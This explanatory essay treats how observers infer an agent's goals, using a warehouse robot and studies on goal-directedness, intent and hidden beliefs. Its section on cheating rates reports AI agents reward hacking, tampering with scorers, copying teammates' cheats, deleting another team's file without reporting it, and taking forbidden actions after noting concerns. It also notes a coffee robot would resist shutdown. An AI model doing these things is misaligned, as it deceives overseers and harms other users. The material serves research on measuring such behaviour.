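The calculation counts the robot's decisions, but an observer may not see them all. Burgess points out that an observer who samples at fixed intervals cannot see changes that happen faster than the sampling interval. Suppose the robot makes a round trip between the dock and the charger every 60 seconds. An observer who looks once a minute always finds it in the same place and may conclude that it is parked. One who looks every 40 seconds sees a cycle that seems to take two minutes. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which Burgess cites, requires more than two looks per cycle, so the observer must look more often than every 30 seconds.

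Faster sampling helps only until the observer has caught every decision, since more pictures of the same decision add no evidence.

Burgess also makes every assessment depend on the assessor's own schedule and rate of time, and observers generally do not know how fast another agent reacts. If a robot that could make twenty decisions in two seconds pauses for that long, an observer could reasonably read the pause as hesitation. A slower robot may simply not have reached its next decision in that time. Passing reports along a chain adds more delay. If the robot reports to a dispatcher who updates a public screen once a minute, someone watching the screen continuously still gets only one update a minute. Burgess notes that to lose nothing, each agent in such a chain would need to sample twice as fast as the one before it, which is impossible in general.

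### Forgetting old evidence

So far the robot has kept one destination, but its habits may change over weeks of observation, making old records misleading. An ordinary average adapts slowly. If the robot favours the dock on 70 per cent of 1,000 steps and then favours the charger on 70 per cent, the dock's average takes another 1,000 steps to fall to one half.

Burgess recommends a running average that gradually forgets:

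new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest observation

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. In the version above, a higher λ means a longer memory, because an observation's weight is multiplied by λ at each later step. Burgess's paper attaches λ to the old average in one equation and to the latest observation in others, which reverses its meaning, so a value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing which convention it follows. This kind of average requires the agent to store only one number, whereas an average over the last 100 observations requires it to store all 100.

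A higher λ makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change of intent. Suppose each step towards the dock scores 1 and each step towards the charger scores 0. With λ at 0.9, the average for a robot bound for the dock fluctuates around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the robot changes destination, the average moves halfway to its new level in about 7 steps. With λ at 0.99, the standard deviation falls to 0.03, but moving halfway takes 69 steps.

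The observer also has to choose what to average. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied language models managing a simulated share portfolio, where a model could pursue high profits or low emissions but not both. They scored each model on its current holdings rather than its whole history, so a model that strayed and then returned to its assigned goal could recover a perfect score. But current holdings also reflect earlier decisions. In one test, the goal was already profit when models took over a portfolio that a weaker model had built while pursuing low emissions. Most of them spent new money on profitable shares but kept many of the old low-emission ones. Their purchases alone would suggest a complete switch to profit, although their holdings suggested a mixture of goals. Menon and colleagues count this as drift from the goal because the instructions required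 the models to use the whole budget, including shares they already held.

### A robot that changes destination

Forgetting treats all old evidence alike. A hidden Markov model instead represents the change explicitly. It treats the destination as a hidden state that may switch between one step and the next, with a probability that depends only on the current state. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact rule for two alternatives. If H is the probability of a switch at each step, the observer first adjusts the previous probability of the dock:

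P(dock before the next step) = (1 − H) × P(dock) + H × P(charger)

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the new step. If H is 0, this is the ordinary calculation for a fixed goal, and if H is 0.5, only the latest step affects the result.

Suppose the robot takes ten steps in a row towards the dock, then receives a new order and starts stepping towards the charger. An observer who assumes a fixed goal has by then reached odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the dock, and needs ten steps towards the charger just to return to even odds. An observer who allows a 5 per cent chance of a switch at each step responds much sooner:

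| Steps towards the charger | P(dock), fixed goal | P(dock), 5% chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.13 |

The second observer's certainty is limited because the robot might have just changed its mind. Before each new step, the observer's odds can never exceed (1 − H)/H, which is 19 to 1. However long the robot heads straight for the dock, the observer's probability that it is bound there settles at about 96 per cent, and the odds never reach 99 to 1. This observer is also easier to mislead. Three steps in a row towards the charger would reverse its conclusion, and a robot still bound for the dock has a 2.7 per cent chance of making its next three steps that way.

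People seem to adjust for the rate of change in a similar way. In one of Glaze and colleagues' experiments, participants judged which of two triangles was producing a series of stars, while the chance that the source would switch varied between blocks of trials from 5 to 95 per cent. For 43 of 48 participants, a model whose assumed switching rate varied between blocks explained their choices better than one with a constant rate. The rates that best fitted their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates, which suggests that participants did adjust, though imperfectly.

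An observer who cannot estimate H can use a change-point test instead. Xie and colleagues describe the best-known one, E. S. Page's cumulative sum test (CUSUM). To detect a switch from the dock to the charger, the observer adds 1 to a score for each step towards the charger and subtracts 1 for each step towards the dock, but never lets the score fall below 0. While the robot is heading for the dock, the score stays near 0. After a switch, the score rises, and the observer raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold.

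With a threshold of 6 and a score that starts at 0, the alarm comes on average about 13 steps after the switch. A robot that never switches sets off a false alarm about once every 690 steps. Lowering the threshold to 3 cuts the delay to about 6 steps but produces a false alarm about every 44 steps. This trade-off depends on the same divergence that determined the watching time for a fixed goal. Xie and colleagues show that, as the permitted rate of false alarms falls towards zero, the shortest achievable delay approaches the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the divergence.

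The test works well only if the observer is looking for the right change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure poorly matched to the change may have little or no power to detect it, and that the direction of a future change is by definition unknown. If the robot keeps going to the dock but starts carrying away goods it was supposed to deliver, a score based on left and right turns will not change.

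An alarm also doesn't identify what caused the change in behaviour. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons a deployed language model's behaviour might shift, including new kinds of prompts, different users and model updates. In the warehouse, the cause may be that someone closed an aisle.

### One mixed intent or two alternating ones

The agent may also have more than one aim at once. Burgess and Dunbar (2024), in *A Promise Theory Perspective on The Role of Intent in Group Dynamics*, hold that an agent's intentional behaviour is rarely singular and could be a mixture of goals with different priorities. This makes it harder to infer intent from how often the agent does each thing. A robot might go to the delivery point half the time and the charger half the time because it weighs delivery against charging before every trip, or because it makes deliveries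 all morning and spends the afternoon returning to the charger between small errands.

Suppose two robots each make five trips to the dock and five to the charger. The first chooses its destination independently each time, while the second pursues one aim for a long stretch before switching. These trips can occur in 252 different orders, and only two of them put all the trips to one place before all the trips to the other. Given those totals, the first robot has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing one of these two orders, whereas the second would often do so. Strict alternation between the dock and the charger would cast equal doubt on independent choice, since it also accounts for only two of the 252 orders.

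The difference is harder to detect when each intent is noisy. For example, one robot steps towards the dock or the charger with equal probability, while another alternates between a dock phase, when it steps towards the dock with probability 0.7, and a charger phase, when that probability is 0.3. The second robot has a 5 per cent chance of changing phase at each step. Both step towards the dock half the time, but the first repeats its previous direction 50 per cent of the time and the second 57 per cent. An observer who uses only these repeats needs roughly 440 steps to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the alternating robot. Longer patterns in the sequence would provide more evidence. If the chance of changing phase at each step, H, is 0.5, the order of the steps can't distinguish the two robots. An observer who samples too slowly loses the same information, even when the phases are long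 enough to detect.

Averaging over many agents or runs raises the same problem. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed a model's instructions after 15 steps and watched for 10 more. Nearly every run followed either the profit goal or the emissions goal perfectly. If half of a model's runs had followed each goal, their average would have looked like an even compromise, though hardly any single run made one.

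Some methods infer an agent's goals and its switches between them together. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits a reward function for each hidden intention and the probabilities of moving between them. For mice in a labyrinth, it found an "exploring" intention that tended to give way to a "tired" one, which led the animal back to the entrance and usually lasted until the end of the trial. Switching ran mostly one way, a pattern visible in the order of events but not in their frequencies alone.

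A plain Markov chain does not record how the agent reached its current state, so it cannot represent a robot that gives up on the dock after being blocked several times. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain with a small neural network that summarises the trajectory so far. They tested it on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier raised the agent's chance of abandoning the goal by 15 percentage points, up to 90 per cent. The network's estimate followed the rising frustration and switched sharply after repeated barriers. A Markov-chain model predicted the agent's actions almost as well but was worse at recovering what the agent valued after it gave up.

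Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations, where a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. The method separated their movements into seeking water, returning home and exploring, and predicted held-out movements better than an earlier method with a short fixed memory. The researchers chose the number of intentions themselves. Prediction kept improving as they allowed more, but they settled on three, partly because the gains levelled off after that and partly because they already knew that the task involved water and a way home.

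## Telling aimed behaviour from habit, accident and side effect

Goal inference can return a goal even when the agent has none. Suppose the brake fails on a parked warehouse trolley, which rolls down a slight slope towards the dock. An observer who considers only two goals, delivering to the dock and going to the charger, soon becomes almost certain that the trolley is making a delivery, because each metre it rolls fits the first goal better than the second. The observer needs a way to tell whether an agent has a goal at all before asking which one it has.

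Burgess's definition of intent, a persistent bias that shows up as a stable distribution, does little to separate aimed behaviour from habit, accident and side effect. A loaded die that lands on six in half its throws satisfies the definition, although only the person who loaded it intended anything. A river satisfies it too, although the slope at each point explains everything the water does. If someone dams the river, the water rises until it flows out another way, which can look determined, but it will stay in a hollow even when a much lower valley lies just over the ridge. A reflex is harder to classify. A tap below the kneecap reliably makes the leg kick as part of the body's system for keeping its balance, but the person doesn't choose to do it. Burgess wants his terms to reach at least this far, and suggests that for a molecule, accepting a promise may amount to docking with another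 molecule.

Burgess cautions that repeated behaviour may show only an inherited bias, and this applies to the knee-jerk reflex. An observer who tapped the knee a thousand more times would measure the reflex more precisely but gain no evidence that it was deliberate. The observer learns more by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour still leads to the same result.

### The intentional stance

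The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies an observer can use to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what they know about how the thing is built. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as having beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act on them rationally. Dennett held that an observer is justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

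*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For a program that plays the board game Go, the intentional description, "it wants to win", is far shorter than a mechanical one. The network that picks moves in DeepMind's AlphaGo can play at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers.

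An observer may still be inclined to take the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system. Whether they should depends on how much shorter and more accurate it makes their predictions, and both can be measured.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a comparison of two hypotheses. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by what it is trying to achieve. If the two are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

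P(agent | trajectory) = P(trajectory | agent) / [P(trajectory | agent) + P(trajectory | device)]

Each likelihood on the right is a weighted average, taken over all candidate goals for the agent hypothesis and all candidate rules for the device hypothesis. Almost any path will fit some complicated rule, but that rule is one of a vast number, so it contributes little to the average. In the most general version of the theory, a rule's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down.

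To test the idea, the researchers moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They defined an agent as something that usually takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, and a device as something that chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in the square ahead. More than 100 trillion device rules are possible. The table shows how surprising each path was under these two hypotheses, measured as −ln P(trajectory). A lower number means a better explanation.

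| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

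The direct path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout path took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, yet it favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1 because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The path that changed balloons is attributed to an agent only because the agent hypothesis allowed for changes of goal. With a single fixed goal, the path's surprise rises to 92.1 and the device hypothesis fits better. An observer who doesn't allow for changes of goal can therefore mistake a purposeful agent for a device.

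This comparison can mislead if it omits the true explanation, just as a list of goals can if it omits the true goal. The formula gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but a hypothesis that gave each of the four directions an equal chance would have had a surprise of 138.6 over the 100 moves, lower than that of either explanation. The circling path could likewise belong to a guard robot on patrol, which was not among the four goals considered.

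Orseau and colleagues also note that a long enough device rule can contain a complete planner and so imitate any agent. The planner adds a fixed length to the rule, so if computing time is ignored, the agent hypothesis can gain only a limited advantage however long the observer watches. They suggest penalising rules that take a long time to run. The distinction between agents and devices then depends partly on how much computation the observer has available, and they accept that the probability they assign to a system being an agent is subjective.

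### How much better than chance

A yes-or-no comparison suits a stone better than it suits a clumsy animal that gets what it wants most of the time. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the degree to which behaviour is aimed at something. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number in the same way as a reward function. It then asks how much better an observer could predict the agent by assuming that it pursues this utility than by guessing at random:

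MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln P(action | situation, β) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and P(action | situation, β) comes from the noisily rational rule. The average is over what the agent actually does, and if it makes several decisions, their contributions are added. Because the formula uses whichever β predicts best, an agent doesn't have to be competent to get a positive score, and doubling every utility doesn't change the score.

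The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end, each equally often. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best β is then ln 2, which predicts exactly those proportions, and the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

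Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

These scores are in nats, so an observer can use them to check Burgess's claim that a single event is no evidence of intent. One run towards the cheese is only 1.6 times as likely from the 80 per cent mouse as from a random one (0.8 against 0.5). Reaching a ratio of 99 to 1 takes about 24 runs on average.

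MEG separates an aim from a bias. A mouse that always runs left is perfectly persistent, so it has intent by Burgess's definition. But it finds the cheese only half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour, and its MEG for cheese is 0. If six always wins, the loaded die seems to favour the player, and its MEG for winning is about 0.29. If someone draws a new winning number before each throw, the die keeps landing on six, but its MEG for winning likewise falls to 0.

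The score does not distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that failing every time is no accident, and they mention that a minus sign could mark the difference. They also prove that a system always scores 0 for outcomes it cannot influence.

Success at an easier task is also weaker evidence that an agent is trying. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff, and the researchers gradually enlarged the goal from one square to four. The agent's score for that goal fell, even though it behaved optimally every time. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though it wanted those squares in particular.

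The choice of outcome to measure is the weakest part of the method. The mouse that always runs left scores 0 for cheese, but the full 0.69 for being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues note that any agent with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if the observer counts the agent's own actions as the outcome, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell an observer little. An agent can also get a misleadingly low score because nobody thought to measure what it cares about, and a low score may reflect poor ability rather than a weak aim. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove the agent has no goal. The calculation also requires trying out different policies in the agent's environment, which someone who can only watch can't do.

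In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They object that researchers who test behaviour have to look for objectives that nobody has specified, and that those who look for goals in a model's internal states have trouble deciding what counts as a goal. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, as biologists do with organisms.

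Much of this criticism is compatible with the two formal methods, whose results already depend on which hypotheses or variables the observer chooses. The results still aren't arbitrary, because two observers who agree to ask about cheese and see the same runs will both calculate 0.19. But the criticism does rule out treating that number as a property of the mouse alone, like its weight. It applies more strongly to a claim such as "this model is highly goal-directed" than to "this model's behaviour depends on where the cheese is".

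### Intended outcomes and side effects

Even an agent that clearly has a goal causes many things it is not aiming at. Every time the warehouse robot drives to the dock, it wears down its tyres and makes a forklift wait. The forklift's wait appears in the observer's log as regularly as the robot's arrival, so the observer cannot tell from frequency which one the robot is aiming at.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, separate intended outcomes from side effects by asking whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. In their basic definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was certain to cause the same outcome.

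In their main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4, so burning it leaves him 6 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and he would leave the garage alone. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the fire 6. He would still light it, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

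An agent can foresee an outcome without intending it in this sense, which corresponds to what lawyers call direct intent. The wider legal notion of indirect intent also includes side effects that the agent knew were almost certain, so by that standard Bob did intend to destroy the car. The narrower definition identifies Bob's reasons for acting, not how much blame he deserves.

An agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot built to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine, because it would skip either step if somebody else had already done it. If people might switch it off before the coffee is ready, it also intends to prevent that, although nobody gave it that aim. Some actions need several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would persuade her. Under the full definition,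 the intended outcomes are therefore the smallest set that together account for the choice, which excludes side effects such as the newsletter the charity sends her.

An agent's intent depends on the world as the agent sees it. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

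An observer can't see Bob's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. The observer or an experimenter fixes the outcome in advance, and if the agent then behaves differently, it intended the outcome. They prove that this agrees with the subjective definition when the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that it chooses the best policy under every such change to its environment, and when it changes its behaviour only to gain utility. In practice, the observer's causal model must also match the agent's. If the insurer has already paid but Bob hasn't opened the letter, he will burn down the garage anyway, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he didn't want the money.

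The behavioural test works well on habits. Ward and colleagues apply it to programs trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on the standard levels, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for what it did. A second program, trained with the coin in many different places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. An observer who saw only the standard levels would naturally say that the first program wanted the coin too, because it reached the coin reliably there and could look exactly like the second.

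Language models are harder to test because the prompt has to be reworded to say that an outcome is already guaranteed, and the new words can change the model's answer for other reasons. In a trial by Ward and colleagues, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to get emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get them help. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers think GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive, or that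 the mention may have shifted its priorities from being helpful to avoiding harm.

### What a cheating rate shows

These distinctions matter when interpreting safety tests of AI agents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a task's check. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

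A gap that large is not due to luck, although smaller ones might be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If the 62.8 per cent rate holds up in repeated tests, it is a persistent bias and so counts as intent under Burgess's definition. It is also hard to explain by accidents, since random mistakes would usually make an agent fail a check rather than pass it.

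An average over 25 scenarios can hide the same kind of split as an average over many runs. A model that always cheated in some scenarios and never in others could have a rate close to 62.8 per cent. Its behaviour would then depend on the situation, and a different choice of scenarios would change the overall rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, found a very strong dependence of this kind in experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves.

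Some of Vaid's experiments also bear on whether the agents cheated to get their work accepted. These experiments changed only the label on the teammate's cheat, which said it had been accepted or rejected. Agents that cheat to gain acceptance should avoid a method that has just failed. Nearly all the agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. The prospect of acceptance made some difference, but much of the cheating looks more like imitation, unless the agents expected a rejected cheat to work the second time.

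The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan's category includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intended to delete the file, as a means of freeing space. The other team's loss was probably a side effect, like Alice's car, because the agent would have had the same reason to delete the file if that team had already lost its work. Deleting the file and rewriting the scorer in order to pass both count as cheating, although they are quite different.

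Counts of cheating can also be wrong. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspectors and language-model judges unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more dependable, but it still doesn't show why the agent used the loophole.

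Ward and colleagues' test could help explain why an agent tampers with its scorer. An experimenter could tell the agent that its work will pass whatever it does. If the agent then stops tampering, it was tampering in order to pass. If it continues, the cause may be a habit left over from training, which would be the machine equivalent of Burgess's inherited bias, or the agent may not believe what it was told.

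Gray Swan's rate does not show whether an agent foresaw the effects of its action. The rate would be the same whether the agent that deleted the shared file knew that another team needed it or took it for an abandoned copy. Agents' written reasoning can give some evidence of foresight. In AISI's tests, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. A model that mentions a rule before breaking it has at least represented the rule. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found that the model wrote out an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

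## Hidden variables: beliefs, abilities and resources

The agent that deleted the shared file would have left the same record of actions whatever it believed about the other team. Agents with different goals can also act alike if they differ in something else the observer cannot see.

Suppose the warehouse robot turns towards the charger. It may want to charge, or it may want to reach the dock but have a map that wrongly marks the dock as closed, or a worn steering motor that makes left turns difficult. Its planner may look only a few metres ahead and have missed the way to the dock, or the robot may be repeating a route it learned on the night shift. The hidden variables in the other four explanations are a belief, an ability, a limit on computing effort and a habit. Burgess writes that a quantitative model of an agent might have to explain finite resources and interior constraints, among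 other things. A review passage in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists beliefs, preferences, costs, habits and intelligence among the things that observers infer from what others do.

### Two unknowns instead of one

An observer can handle a hidden variable by treating it as a second unknown alongside the goal. Write g for the goal and h for the hidden variable. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior, which is a probability for every combination of the two:

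P(g, h | trajectory) is proportional to P(trajectory | g, h) × P(g, h)

To get the probability of a goal on its own, the observer adds up the combinations that contain it:

P(g | trajectory) = the sum, over every possible h, of P(g, h | trajectory)

Statisticians call this summing out, or marginalising, the hidden variable. Picking the most probable value of h and treating it as correct can give a very different answer.

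Suppose that, based on past records, the robot wants the dock with probability 0.8 and the charger with probability 0.2. Whichever it wants, it believes the dock is closed with probability 0.3. If it wants the dock but believes the dock is closed, it heads for the charger instead. As before, each step goes towards the robot's destination with probability 0.7 and towards the other place with probability 0.3.

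The robot now takes three steps towards the charger. An observer who ignores belief compares 0.8 × 0.3³, or 0.0216, for the dock with 0.2 × 0.7³, or 0.0686, for the charger. The probability that the robot wants the dock is 0.0216 / 0.0902, or 0.24. An observer who includes belief has four combinations to consider:

| Robot wants | Robot believes the dock is | Prior | Probability of the three steps | Posterior |
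|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Open | 0.56 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Dock | Closed | 0.24 | 0.343 | 0.50 |
| Charger | Open | 0.14 | 0.343 | 0.29 |
| Charger | Closed | 0.06 | 0.343 | 0.12 |

Adding the two rows for the dock gives 0.59, so the same three steps that made the dock look unlikely now make it more likely than not. The observer's probability that the robot thinks the dock is closed has also risen, from 0.3 to 0.62.

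Watching for longer will not settle which goal the robot has. If the calculation ignored the robot's beliefs, more steps towards the charger would push the probability that the robot wants the dock towards zero. With beliefs included, that probability never falls below 0.545, because a robot that wants the dock has a 30 per cent chance of behaving exactly like one that wants to charge. The likelihood ratio in favour of the charger therefore cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

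Steps towards the dock are much less ambiguous. Three of them raise the probability that the robot wants the dock to 0.98 if the observer ignores belief and 0.97 if they include it, because a robot that wants to charge has no reason to go to the dock, whether it thinks the dock is open or closed. For steps towards the charger, the result depends heavily on the prior probability that the robot thinks the dock is closed. If that prior were 5 per cent instead of 30, then after three steps towards the charger, the probability that the robot wants the dock would be 0.33. The observer has to estimate the prior from evidence other than the three steps, such as a record of how often the dock closes.

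### What people infer from a wasted walk

The closed-dock calculation has one hidden belief, which stays fixed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to agents that look around and change their minds. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees a Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears in the scene.

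The model reaches the same conclusion by combining four probabilities. For a single action A, with desires D, a situation S, and beliefs B₀ before looking and B₁ after, the joint posterior is proportional to

P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | what he sees, B₀) × P(what he sees | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the terms are the prior, the chance of seeing what he saw from where he stood, his belief update, and his noisily rational choice of action. Each step also carries a small penalty, since a student who didn't mind walking might have gone round the building for no particular reason.

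In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed was in the hidden spot. The researchers designed 78 scenarios but analysed 73, leaving out five that did not fit a rational agent. In a second experiment, 176 people watched an agent search for lunch and inferred the positions of three food carts that only the agent could see. Participants knew which carts he preferred, but not which ones were open. The table shows the correlation between each of four models and people's average ratings.

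| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row matters most for inferring goals. Removing false beliefs from the model made it useless at judging beliefs, as expected, but also worse at judging desires. An observer who cares only about the agent's goal therefore still needs to consider what the agent believes.

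The last row is a reason for caution, because a formula that doesn't model minds, and instead scores movement towards and away from each truck, matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did. It failed to match their ratings of desires, and the researchers had to fit it separately to each experiment, using 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second. As with the earlier experiments on aliens in mazes, all these figures measure agreement with human judgement, and nobody checked the judgements against a real student's wishes.

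The cart experiment reverses the usual problem of inferring what an agent wants. An observer who already knows the agent's goal can infer its beliefs from its movements, and learn about the world from those beliefs. If the dispatcher knows that the robot has orders for the dock, the probability that the robot believes the dock is closed rises from 0.30 to 0.84 after it takes three steps towards the charger.

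### Choosing which variables to include

Baker and colleagues chose belief, desire and perception in advance as the relevant variables. An observer in an unfamiliar situation also has to choose which variables are relevant. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice with a language model. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know.

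AutoToM starts with a short description of events and a question about somebody's mental state. The language model proposes the fewest hidden variables that might answer it, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program then applies Bayes' rule and sums out every variable the question does not ask about. It scores the result by

score = −(uncertainty of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

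AutoToM measures uncertainty as the entropy of the answer's probabilities, which is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.69 when two answers are equally likely. It tries adding a variable, such as a goal, and keeps it if the score improves. If the score is still below −0.69, it adds an earlier moment of the story and repeats the process.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The task is to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model includes what she may have seen and what she may believe, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she does. Adding her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using those roses raises the probability to 0.97 and improves the score from −0.73 to −0.20.

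AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, answered 81 per cent of questions correctly across five sets of tests, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-4o alone. Models with variables specified by hand scored 83 per cent. AutoToM scored 72 per cent when it always used the same full set of variables, so letting it choose its variables helped. Goals were harder to infer than beliefs. On questions about people looking for objects in a home, AutoToM got 89 per cent right about beliefs and 62 per cent right about goals.

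The scoring rule rewards certainty whether or not the answer is correct. For the robot, the calculation that ignores belief scores −0.57, and the one that includes it scores −0.72. AutoToM would therefore leave belief out and keep the more confident answer of 0.24, unless its language model had included belief from the start. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes fails to recognise that a variable is relevant.

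Researchers have since applied the idea to robots and to records of movement. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, each seeing the target from a different side. For each target the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what the person would do from where they stand, then compares that prediction with what they did.

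Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built something close to a large version of the closed-dock problem. Simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, all open, but some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. A neural network estimates each pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips, and compares those with five recent trips to estimate beliefs. A pedestrian who has stopped going to their usual café, for example, may think it has closed. The network predicts the next destination from these estimates and the path so far, so an experimenter can change an estimated belief by hand and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed made the network less likely to predict it, though the researchers describe the effect as complex.

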